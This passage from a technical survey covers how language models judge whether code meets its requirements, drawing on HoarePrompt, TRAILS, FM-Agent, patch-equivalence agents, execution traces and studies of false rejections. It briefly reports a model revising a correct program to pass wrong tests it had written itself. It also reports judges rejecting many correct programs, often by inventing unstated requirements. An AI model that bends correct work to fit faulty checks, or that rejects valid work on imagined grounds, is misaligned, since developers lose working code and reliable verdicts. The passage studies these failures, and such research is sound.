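The full method used an average of 208 million tokens per model, 64 times as many as the step-by-step prompt. Much of this total comes from repeating the same worked examples in every query. A developer could remove the examples by training a model on the task, and the method would then use 39 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt. Without unrolling, the method used only 6.4 times as many and achieved a little under half of the full method's gain.

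None of the competing methods was given a similar number of tokens. Asking the step-by-step judge 64 times and taking a majority vote would use 64 times the tokens, but it would help little if the judge gives almost the same verdict every time, as its average confidence of 0.963 suggests. Using the tokens for better tests looks more promising, because wrong calculations caused most of the false rejections with tests. The experiments show that state descriptions plus a lot of computation beat a short prompt, but not whether the descriptions are a good way to use that computation.

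### Verdicts as feedback for writing code

In the code-generation experiment, GPT-4.1 solved five more problems out of 100 with verdicts from Bouras and colleagues' method than with model-written tests. But the average share of hidden tests passed was nearly the same, 69.6% with one kind of feedback and 69.5% with the other. With Llama 3.1 70B, the shares were 58.0% and 54.9%, compared with 56.3% for a single attempt without feedback.

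A model can break a correct program by revising it to pass wrong tests. In one problem, a boy adds one cube to a tower or removes one on each move, and the program must determine whether n moves can leave exactly m cubes. Llama's first program was correct, but Llama then wrote tests that treated an empty tower as possible after one move and after five. An odd number of moves can't leave the tower empty, but Llama changed its program to pass the tests.

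In another problem, a state description led to a successful repair. The problem involves finding pairs of numbers whose sum is divisible by x and whose difference is divisible by y. The faulty program added each number's two remainders together and kept only the result modulo y. The comment described this combined value, and the judge pointed out that the separate check for x was missing. The next version stored the two remainders as a pair.

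This experiment excluded problems with several valid outputs, which should have helped the testing method. The baseline allowed only one attempt, so some of the gain over it may come from trying again, regardless of what the feedback contained.

### Newer models

The four judges in the main test date from 2024. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, reran HoarePrompt on three newer open models, with loop unrolling and any hidden reasoning turned off. They used about 300 programs from CoCoClaNeL and about 140 that an older Qwen model had written for LiveCodeBench problems. They also tested their own method, TRAILS.

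| Judge | Programs | Step-by-step prompt | Annotated, no unrolling | TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | CoCoClaNeL | 0.186 | 0.223 | 0.246 |
| Devstral Small 2 | CoCoClaNeL | 0.212 | 0.223 | 0.261 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | CoCoClaNeL | 0.332 | 0.269 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 0.612 | 0.605 | 0.661 |
| Devstral Small 2 | LiveCodeBench | 0.463 | 0.357 | 0.508 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | LiveCodeBench | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.606 |

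On CoCoClaNeL, the annotated programs helped two judges slightly and hurt the third, and the average stayed at about 0.24. On LiveCodeBench, all three judges did worse with the comments. Most of these differences are small given the number of programs, but the rerun showed no sign of the consistent gain that Bouras and colleagues found even with their lower-compute variant. Tambon and Papadakis suggest that the extra reasoning needlessly complicates simple tasks. Since they didn't unroll loops, their results don't test the full method.

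TRAILS avoids several weaknesses of model-written tests. A model invents scenarios and inputs from the requirement, and the computer runs the program on them. A judge then sees the requirement, the input and the real output, but not the code, and decides whether the output is right. In the gcd problem, this judge would see the answer 9 and could check that it is as good as any other. TRAILS accepts a program if the judge approves enough of its outputs, usually 80%.

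TRAILS discards inputs that crash the program, since those inputs might be invalid, so it can miss a bug that shows up only as a crash. Tambon and Papadakis also picked the threshold by comparing results on their test programs, which biases the results in the method's favor. With a threshold of 60%, TRAILS scored slightly below HoarePrompt on CoCoClaNeL for two of the three judges. It used up to about two and a half times as many tokens as HoarePrompt without unrolling. Even so, its results are the best evidence so far that a judge does better with facts from real runs than with inferred descriptions.

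*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the one test with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The test ran a version of HoarePrompt rebuilt for C on 1,403 contest programs, 903 of them faulty. The MCC was 0.81 without unrolling but only 0.41 with it, and unrolling used almost four times as many tokens. Unrolling had given the 2024 models their largest gain, but it seems to have made GPT-5.5's verdicts much less accurate.

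The score of 0.81 doesn't show that state descriptions helped, because GPT-5.5 might have done just as well on plain code. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that HoarePrompt predicted correctness better than methods in which a model writes a formal specification and a verification tool checks the program against it, but the comparison didn't include a model judging plain code. The programs also come from CodeContests, an older collection that GPT-5.5 could have seen in training, although the researchers rewrote them to reduce that risk.

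As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, in which a reasoning model judges the same programs against their requirements with and without state descriptions. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* comes close, with newer models and written summaries of whole functions, but its gains vary with the model and the kind of program, and its verdicts concern only memory safety. The missing comparison matters because a reasoning model can already work through a program's states before it answers, so the descriptions may duplicate work it would do anyway.

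### Do recorded traces help?

Recorded traces avoid the risk of false descriptions. Like descriptions, they contain only what a patient reader could work out from the code and its input, but they save the judge that work.

A trace can save the model a lot of work. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) calculate in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* that a model that simulates each step of a run correctly with probability 0.98 has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of simulating 50 steps without a mistake. With a trace, the model can look up the values and only has to decide whether they make sense.

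Almost all the experiments with traces measure how well models repair or write programs, so they provide only indirect evidence about verdicts. A model asked to repair a program is told that the program is faulty and usually has an input on which it fails. That input and its correct output would be enough for a judge to reject the program. Repair also requires more than judging, since a model may detect that an algorithm is wrong and still be unable to write a better one.

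Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs with a failing test, and sometimes added a trace of the failing run. They used three collections: programs by students, Java programs with planted bugs, and contest submissions. The trace clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. In a third condition, the model wrote its own account of the run before repairing the program. These are the shares of programs for which GPT-4 produced at least one working repair:

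| Collection | Failing test only | With recorded trace | With the model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactory (students) | 88.4% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| HumanEval-Java (planted bugs) | 66.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| RunBugRun (contests) | 57.8% | 58.3% | 62.9% |

On the contest programs, which most resemble CoCoClaNeL, the recorded trace led to only two more repaired programs out of 456. GPT-4 did better with its own account of the execution, but GPT-3.5 did worst with its own accounts on all three collections. A model apparently has to be fairly good at simulating code before its own descriptions are useful.

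In two of the three collections, repairs failed more often when the traces were long. Length may not be the cause, because harder programs often run longer. But Haque and colleagues also had GPT-4 shorten the traces, and the shortened versions gave the most consistent results. That fits the pilot result in which a few well-placed comments worked better than a full set.

Adnan and Kuhn put recorded values next to the lines that produced them, much as HoarePrompt places its comments. They started with tasks that Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after a first attempt and five repair attempts. The model then either started again with traces in its feedback or made six fresh attempts without feedback. HoarePrompt's code-generation experiment lacks this second option as a control.

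| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved with one trace | Solved with fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 (29.5%) | 227 (22.4%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 (4.9%) | 29 (6.5%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the first result, but its table of results gives 299 tasks, which is 29.5%.)

Traces helped on BigCodeBench, whose tasks are mostly practical programming, but gave no clear benefit on the other two benchmarks. On every benchmark, showing the trace of one failing test worked better than showing all the traces. With traces, the share of BigCodeBench repairs that repeated the previous program fell from 28% to 8%.

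LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, and some of its tests are hidden, so the model can't always get a trace of the failure. But traces made almost no difference even when Adnan and Kuhn counted only the visible tests, with 28.5% of programs passing compared with 27.8%. They attribute this to contest programs often failing because the whole algorithm is wrong, in which case a trace accurately records a program doing the wrong thing, but they didn't classify the failures to check. If they are right, traces could still help a judge, which only has to notice that the algorithm is wrong.

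Running the program can also help filter descriptions that a model has written. *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) presents SpecTune, a repair method in which a model writes conditions that should hold at chosen points in a correct program. SpecTune then measures how often each condition holds when tests pass (α) and when they fail (β), and keeps those with a high α and a low β.

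For `largest`, the condition "`best` is in the list" holds at the end of the three passing tests but not the failing test, `[-5, -2, -10]`, so α is 1 and β is 0. The condition "`best` is at least as large as every element" holds in all four runs, so SpecTune would drop it. HoarePrompt has no such filter. SpecTune's filter needs tests with known answers, including a failing one, and a judge working from a requirement alone has no such tests.

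*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the experiment closest to a verdict. Seven models wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a model acting as judge voted on the solutions after seeing how they ran. Adding traces in four formats gave 28 comparisons. The chosen solutions were better with traces in 10, worse in 12 and equally good in 6. All the scores are multiples of 1/26, so the test apparently had only 26 problems, and a single problem could decide a comparison. This is too little data to rule out a modest benefit.

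### Training models on traces

A developer can also put traces into a model's training data, hoping the model learns to follow code on its own. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to repair programs, with and without traces in the training examples. They conclude that traces brought no significant benefit. On a Python repair test, the best trace format improved the three models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.3 points.

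The paper's conclusion about traces is somewhat too negative for writing code. Training without traces gave the best score in seven of nine comparisons, but this count includes models that had no repair training at all. A fairer control is a model trained on the same repair examples without the traces. One trace format, which describes the run in ordinary language, beat that control in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by a few points. On contest problems, the repair training itself had greatly lowered the scores of two of the three models, so there the traces mostly made the drop smaller.

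A much larger training effort produced clearer gains. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of about 30 million Python functions and had a model rewrite the traces in ordinary language. They discarded descriptions that ended with the wrong output and kept about 80 million. With these descriptions in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting a short function's return value rose from 37.5% to 68.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 48.5% to 75.5%.

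The advantage shrank after both versions received further training on predicting outputs. On programs for LiveCodeBench problems, the larger model then scored 79.7% if it had earlier been trained on the descriptions and 75.7% if it had not. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict traces directly. On the same test of short functions, predicting a full trace was competitive with reasoning in words and used 497 tokens instead of 1,164.

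Predicting a program's output is only part of judging it, since a judge must also choose inputs that would expose bugs and know what the output should be. Maimon and colleagues got closer to that task by having models write several solutions to a contest problem, simulate each one on the problem statement's example tests, and submit the one they expected to pass the most tests. This increased the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 percentage points. The example tests included the inputs and correct outputs, so the models only had to predict what their own code would output.

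## What changes when a program has several functions?

The contest programs in CoCoClaNeL average 25 lines, so a judge can read each one whole. Larger programs consist of many functions that call each other, and a judge needs to know what a call does without working through the function's code every time. Hoare logic solves this by giving each function a specification, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. The caller must ensure that the precondition holds before the call, and may then rely on the postcondition. Whoever checks the function assumes the precondition and must show that the postcondition follows.

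Suppose {P} f {Q} is valid and R describes the state just before a call to f. If R implies P, with the actual arguments in place of f's parameters, then Q holds after the call, provided f finishes. If R does not imply P, we can't conclude anything about the result from the triple.

### A helper and its caller

Bouras and colleagues wrote two extra prompts for programs with several functions. In one, the model writes a precondition for each function from the whole program's requirement and the function's own code, but not the code that calls it. In the other, the judge gets all the annotated functions and decides whether together they meet the requirement.

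One worked example in the precondition prompt shows what can go wrong. The requirement is to find out whether two consecutive integers in a list are not prime, and the helper tests a single number n. The sample answer is that n is an integer greater than 1, although the requirement makes no such promise about the list. Here is a shortened version of the helper, with a caller added to complete the program:

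```python
import math

def is_not_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, math.isqrt(n) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return True
    return False

def has_pair(xs):
    for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]):
        if is_not_prime(a) and is_not_prime(b):
            return True
    return False
```

Each function looks reasonable alone. The helper, `is_not_prime`, is right for every n greater than 1, and the caller would be right if the helper were right for every integer. The program should return True for `[1, 4]` because neither number is prime, but it returns False because `is_not_prime(1)` has no divisors to try and returns False. The program crashes when given a negative number.

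State descriptions could hide this bug. The comment "returns True if n is not prime and False otherwise" is accurate for the helper, given the precondition n > 1. A model describing the caller might reuse this comment and write "returns True if two neighbouring elements are both not prime", which matches the requirement but is false.

The formal rule for calls would expose the error, because before the call we know only that `a` is an integer, which does not imply `a > 1`. HoarePrompt's workflow has no separate step for checking this implication, so the judge has to detect the mismatch while reading the functions together.

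It's hard to tell how often this matters. Bouras and colleagues pool the results for all 645 programs, so their scores don't show whether the comments help more or less when a program has several functions. They list reasoning errors across function boundaries among the seven kinds of HoarePrompt mistake they found by hand, but don't report how many of these errors they found.

### Specifications from the caller's side

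*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) applies Hoare-style reasoning in ordinary language to systems with thousands of functions. The paper's tool, FM-Agent, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write each function's specification from how its callers use it, background documents such as a language standard, and the function's own code. The callers are important because a buggy function's code is a poor guide to what the function should do.

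The main example comes from CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic had its coding agent Claude Code write. A function called `from_keyword` decides whether a word is a keyword of C. To save time, it immediately rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16. The list lacks "n", so the function rejects `nullptr`, which became a keyword in the 2023 version of C. When a model wrote the specification from the code alone, it copied the mistake and required the function to reject words starting with letters not on the list. The code fails the specification based on the function's callers, which required it to recognise the keywords of every C standard up to 2023.

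FM-Agent starts with the functions that no other function calls, then moves to the functions they call, so it usually has the specifications of all of a function's callers before it reaches that function. Functions that call each other in a cycle can't be ordered this way, so FM-Agent handles them together and lets the model infer from the callers' code what each function is expected to do.

When several callers use a function F, FM-Agent has to combine what they expect. If caller i needs {Pᵢ} F {Qᵢ}, Ding and colleagues give the combined specification as

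P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

Taken literally, the combined postcondition is too strong. Suppose F returns the sign of a number. One caller passes positive numbers and should get 1, and another passes negative numbers and should get −1. The combined postcondition would require F to return both 1 and −1 for every number except zero. A correct version ties each postcondition to its own precondition: (P₁ → Q₁) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ → Qₙ), where each Pᵢ refers to the state before the call. The error may matter little, because the formula only illustrates the idea, and a language model does the actual merging and can resolve such conflicts.

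In the prime-number program, the caller can pass the helper any integer in the list and works only if the answer is right for each. A specification based on this use has to cover n = 1, where the helper violates its postcondition. FM-Agent would report the bug in the helper, whereas a check against HoarePrompt's precondition would report it at the call. Either report would lead a programmer to the problem.

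### Checking one function at a time

Once the specifications are written, FM-Agent checks each function separately. Like HoarePrompt, it works forward from the precondition, describing the state after each block of code. It then checks whether the description at the end of each path implies the function's postcondition. On the path where `from_keyword` rejects a word early, the description establishes only that the word starts with a letter outside the list. This doesn't imply that the word isn't a keyword, so FM-Agent reports a possible bug.

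When one function calls another, FM-Agent assumes that the called function does what the caller relies on it to do. It can therefore check thousands of functions at the same time, and a mistake in one check does not affect the others. A wrong specification, however, can cause errors in the checks of its own function and every function that calls it.

Its treatment of loops is closer to Hoare's than HoarePrompt's three passes are. The model first guesses what holds after the loop, then looks for a loop invariant that supports the guess. If it finds none, it guesses again. Ding and colleagues chose this order because they found that models describe a loop's result more easily than its invariant.

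Most of this checking happens in ordinary language, so a model can still accept a bad argument. When a condition is precise enough, FM-Agent translates it into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas by fixed rules. FM-Agent treats a condition as vague if its translation contains undefined symbols. For example, "x is greater than 5" becomes an ordinary inequality, but "x is a first name" becomes something like isFirstName(x), which the solver has no definition for, so the language model checks it instead. This test doesn't catch mistranslations, since a precise formula can still mean something different from the original sentence.

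Finally, FM-Agent tries to confirm each suspected bug by running the whole system on up to ten test inputs that it writes. It reports the bug only if one of the inputs triggers it. For `from_keyword`, the test was a short C program that uses `nullptr`, although the call chain from the compiler's entry point to the faulty function contains seven functions. FM-Agent can compare a C compiler's results with those of GCC, an established compiler. Without such a reference, it compares the system's results with the specifications, so an error in a specification could lead it to report a bug that isn't there.

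### What FM-Agent found

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems that coding agents had written.

| System | Type | Lines of code | Functions | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor | machine-learning library | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS | operating system | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | database engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |

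The developers had already thoroughly tested three of the systems and partly tested VibeOS. Many of the 522 bugs are serious, including 111 in CCC that make the compiler generate incorrect code. Others are simple mistakes, such as a network test in VibeOS that fails immediately if its time limit is under 10 milliseconds, because a division rounds the number of attempts down to zero.

The whole run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 12,000 tokens per line of code. HoarePrompt used about 13,000 per line on the contest programs, so it seems that token use per line need not rise with the size of the system.

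These results show that FM-Agent finds real bugs, but not how well it would judge whether a program is correct. The published count covers only confirmed bugs, and nobody knows how many FM-Agent missed, so we can't calculate its false acceptance rate. Ding and colleagues don't claim that a function is correct when FM-Agent finds nothing wrong with it. The tool also can't yet reason about code that runs several processes at once.

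On CCC, FM-Agent found 339 bugs, while a simpler version found 57. The simpler version wrote specifications from the code alone and asked a model directly whether each function met its specification. It lacked both the callers' expectations and the step-by-step state descriptions, and adding them back one at a time would show which matters more. I would guess the callers' expectations do, because a specification copied from buggy code treats the bug as correct behavior, so the checker would miss it.

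### Tracing tests through a repository

Ugare and Chandra also want a model to follow calls between functions, but they don't have it write a specification for each function. Their agent starts from particular tests and reads whatever code those tests use. It can search and open files for up to 100 steps. It cannot run the repository's code or look at the repository's history, but it can run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

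The task is to compare two patches for the same problem and decide whether they would pass and fail the same tests. In the plain version, the agent reasons however it likes before it answers. The other version has a template that requires:

- premises that describe what each patch changes and what the tests check
- for each relevant test, a claim that it passes or fails with each patch, supported by an account of how the code runs
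- a test whose result differs between the patches, or an argument that no such test exists
- a conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence

The accounts of how the code runs are the model's own reasoning, not recorded traces.

An example from Django, a Python framework for websites, shows why the template helps. Two patches are meant to fix a function that printed two-digit years incorrectly for years before 1000. One returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the other returns `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, the first appears to pad the number to "0476" and keep "76". The second divides 476 by 100 and prints the remainder, 76. Without the template, the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent.

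With the template, the agent had to trace the call to `format`, so it searched the file for a definition and found one at line 340. When a function uses a name, Python checks the surrounding file before its built-in functions, so the call goes to Django's `format`, which expects a date. It receives the number 476, tries to read its `day` attribute and crashes. The test for years before 1000 fails with this patch and passes with the other.

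Even careful reasoning about the two expressions alone would not have revealed this. A state description written from the patched function alone could easily have included the same mistake, because the code seems to return the last two digits of the year.

### How much the template helped

Ugare and Chandra first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches that they had chosen to be difficult. Many of the pairs looked alike but had different test results. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

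| | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly, out of 100 | 78 | 93 |
| Different pairs judged correctly, out of 70 | 55 | 58 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Average steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

Nearly all of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where the agent less often mistook differences that did not affect the tests for real ones. It caught only three more real differences, which could be chance. With the template, it still missed 12 of the 70 pairs that really differed and made 19 errors overall. If someone uses the agent to screen patches, a missed difference can let a faulty one through.

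The second test was closer to practical use. The agent was given 200 patches written by another coding agent and compared each one with the known correct patch for the same problem. Half of the 200 were correct.

| Method | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with the problem and both patches | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Single call that also includes the changed files | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| Agent without template | 87.0% | 84.5% |
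| Agent with template | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Letting Opus browse the repository made almost no difference without the template. The template roughly doubled the number of steps, from 20 to 38 for Opus and from 21 to 43 for Sonnet. A simple measure of text similarity between the two patches reached 73%, with a threshold chosen to suit these same patches, so the task is easier than the 50% chance rate suggests. The problems come from SWE-bench, a public collection of real bug reports, and the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Ugare and Chandra argue that this affects all the methods equally. If so, the comparison between methods is fair, but 93% may still be too optimistic for new code.

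The gains on other tasks were less consistent. When the agent had to find the faulty lines behind 90 Java bugs, the template raised the share that Opus fully located in its top five guesses from 43.3% to 47.8%, but Sonnet's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

### Errors that remain

Ugare and Chandra examined the patches that Opus still misjudged with the template. Sometimes Opus assumed what a function did instead of tracing it, even though the template required a trace. When a library's code was not in the repository, it guessed what a function did from its name. In other cases it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that no test would detect it.

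An agent can also reason thoroughly and still stop one function too soon. In a separate set of questions about code, the agent was asked whether a check for a missing build directory was necessary. It traced five functions, found a way for the directory to be missing, and concluded that the check was needed. This was wrong because a function later in the chain already handled that case. The template had made the wrong answer longer and more convincing.

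*Agentic Interpretation* tries to reduce unsupported claims by moving some decisions from the model into ordinary software. The model submits pieces of evidence, and the software rejects a verdict if a required piece is missing or if the recorded evidence contradicts the verdict. This method did better than both a plain agent and Ugare and Chandra's template on every reported measure of patch acceptance.

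The largest gains were in rejecting faulty patches. The study measures this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the agent catches most faulty patches and most of its rejections are right. On one set of recent repository problems, F1 rose from 0.256 with the plain agent to 0.543 for the open model GLM-5, and from 0.032 to 0.496 for Qwen3-Next-80B. A score of 0.032 means the plain agent caught hardly any faulty patches or nearly all its rejections were wrong.

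The software can confirm that a line of code cited by the model exists, but it can't check whether the model interpreted that line correctly. In the Django example, a citation of the line that calls `format` would pass this check even if the model treated the call as one to Python's built-in function.

### Matching a patch and meeting a requirement

Ugare and Chandra's 93% isn't comparable to the results on CoCoClaNeL. Their agent had a correct patch and the tests to guide it, while a judge on CoCoClaNeL had to infer the correct behaviour and identify the difficult inputs itself.

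Comparing a program with a correct one and checking it against its requirement can also lead to different verdicts. The faulty version of `largest`, which starts with `best = 0`, passes the same three tests as the corrected version, which starts with `best = xs[0]`. The two are therefore equivalent by Ugare and Chandra's definition, although only one meets the requirement. If we demanded the same behaviour on every input, we would reject some correct programs. The corrected `largest` crashes on an empty list, while another version might return `None`. Both meet the requirement because it excludes empty lists.

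Training data often includes a correct patch and tests, so comparing a proposed patch with the correct one can be useful there. In code review, there is normally no second patch to compare against. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that relying on known tests limits where their method applies.

### Longer chains of calls

Two studies measured how well models follow function calls in real repositories. Both asked models to predict what happens during a run, not to judge whether the program is correct.

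*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, each with more and less reasoning, on 500 Python problems. On average, the models correctly predicted a function's output for 72% of the simpler half and 36% of the more complex half, which came entirely from real projects. The problems that models got wrong involved more functions on average. When there were more functions, models also tended to be worse at predicting the values in loops (correlation of −0.61) and which branches would run (−0.47).

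These correlations don't show that the calls themselves cause the errors, because code with many calls tends to be difficult in other ways too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted outputs, its success correlated more strongly with the number of independent paths through the code (−0.59) than with dependencies between classes (−0.35) or within a class (−0.23). Liu and colleagues also count functions rather than measure how deeply calls are nested. A function that calls ten helpers directly therefore gets the same count as a chain of eleven functions in which each calls the next, though the chain may be harder to follow.

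*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about a single function from questions about calls. Its benchmark, SWE-FLUX, has 480 questions about 12 Python repositories, with answers recorded from actual runs. The five models tested could read the repositories but not run them. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 38% of the questions correctly.

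| Subject of the question | Number of questions | GPT-5.4 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through one function, one test | 23 | 70% | 54% |
| Calls between functions, one test | 78 | 26% | 16% |
| Paths through one function, several tests | 25 | 28% | 22% |
| Calls between functions, several tests | 20 | 15% | 8% |
| Where values come from, one test | 59 | 7% | 2% |

The median question involves a run with 603 function calls, 28 different functions and calls nested eight deep. Questions about calls in a single test involve a median of 46 different functions.

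Small errors could add up over that many functions. In a preliminary experiment for FM-Agent, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If a model were that reliable on each of 46 functions and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right about 52% of the time. GPT-5.4's 26% is well below that, probably because functions in real repositories are harder or because the models make mistakes when following execution from one function to the next.

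Taherkhani and colleagues found evidence that models lose track of which functions a program calls. In one case, a model listed 41 functions when the run had used only 15 that the question covered. In another, it listed about 200 and missed more than 100. The models also tended to overlook calls that Python makes automatically, such as those that run when a program reads or changes an object's attribute.

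The scoring makes the task look somewhat harder than it is, because one wrong entry in a long list makes the whole answer wrong. But of the 299 wrong GPT-5.4 answers that Taherkhani and colleagues inspected, only 5% were near misses and another 2% had the right content in the wrong form. The limit of 25 tool calls may matter more. Ugare and Chandra's agents averaged about 40 steps with the template, and they only had to decide whether two patches gave the same test results.

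That difference in the task also helps explain how agents can judge 93% of patches correctly while models do badly on SWE-FLUX. A verdict may depend on only one or two calls. In the Django example, an agent that found the right definition of `format` could reject the patch without listing any other functions the test used.

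## Why do some tests find too many rejections and others too many acceptances?

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results on which mistake a judge makes more often. Jin and Chen asked five models to judge short Python functions, and the models rejected many correct programs but accepted few faulty ones. Bayer and colleagues asked 14 models to judge C programs and found the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both studies, rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct Python functions, depending on the collection and the prompt, but only 5% of the correct C programs. The two studies would therefore lead a team to adjust its judge in opposite directions.

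### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen used over 700 tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections. Each task had a requirement in ordinary language, a correct program and a faulty one. The HumanEval bugs are deliberate changes to correct solutions, each labelled by type. The faulty MBPP programs join the start of a faulty solution to the rest of the correct one.

Each judge answered three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. All three asked for the verdict first, so it could be affected by the instructions but not by the explanation or correction written after it. This table shows the results on HumanEval's 164 tasks, with the prompts in the same order.

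| Judge | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the third prompt it avoided the 4 false acceptances it had made with the first, but it rejected 77 more correct programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, started from the same error rates and changed much less. It did worse on MBPP, where it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs with the first prompt and 62.3% with the third. On QuixBugs it rejected 40% and 50%. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval with the second prompt, so asking for an explanation did not always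 make a judge stricter.

Jin and Chen also sorted the models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the program's logic was supposedly wrong or incomplete, often without an input that would show it. 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% on a supposed error at a boundary (such as < where the code needed ≤), and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare.

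Some of these rejections may be reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a description can fit several behaviours and the reference solution may implement only one of them, so a judge that plausibly reads the description another way may reject the solution. The third prompt also included an instruction to ignore indentation errors. This is odd for Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, and it suggests that some of the code may have been badly formatted.

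### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen built a filter for cases where a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both pass and give the same outputs, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the verdict to "correct". It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again up to twice.

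| Judge and collection | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0% → 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 88.7% → 40.0% | 0% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 61.2% → 27.2% | 5.3% → 5.6% |

These are large improvements, but the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. Anybody who has those tests can run them, and the reference solutions should pass, so the many false rejections that remain need explaining. One likely cause is the extra tests that GPT-4o writes. If it writes a test for a requirement that the judge invented, the correct program fails, the "fixed" program passes, and the filter keeps the rejection. In code review without good tests, the filter would depend entirely on generated tests like these.

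The starting figures also differ from those in the main experiment. With the same prompt on HumanEval, Claude rejected 36.0% of the correct programs there and 46.0% here, so differences of a few points between prompts are weak evidence.

### Strictness and skill

A judge can reject more faulty programs because it has become better at recognising them or because it rejects more programs of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the judge scores each program by how faulty it looks and rejects those above a threshold. The judge's skill, d′, is the distance between the average scores of faulty and correct programs, measured in units of the spread within each group. Its strictness depends on c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

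Let H be the share of faulty programs that the judge rejects and F the share of correct programs that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that cannot tell faulty programs from correct ones has a d′ of 0, however many it rejects. A negative c means the judge leans towards rejection, and a positive c means it leans towards acceptance.

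GPT-4o's H on HumanEval reaches 100%, which would make d′ infinite. The usual correction is to add half a case to each count. With that correction, d′ falls from 2.6 for the first prompt to 2.1 for the third, and c falls from −0.6 to −1.7. The longer prompt made GPT-4o much stricter, with no sign that it made the model better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ stayed near 2.6 and c fell from −0.6 to −1.0.

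*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift on a task without code. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. Each recommendation came with an account of the checks an assistant had supposedly made, and the researchers varied only how detailed this account was and how they labelled the evidence. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But one model's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer, while the rates of two Claude Opus models barely changed. The evidence of each error was always visible, so the models had almost no room to improve at spotting errors. Still, the results show that extra text around an unchanged answer can make a judge stricter.

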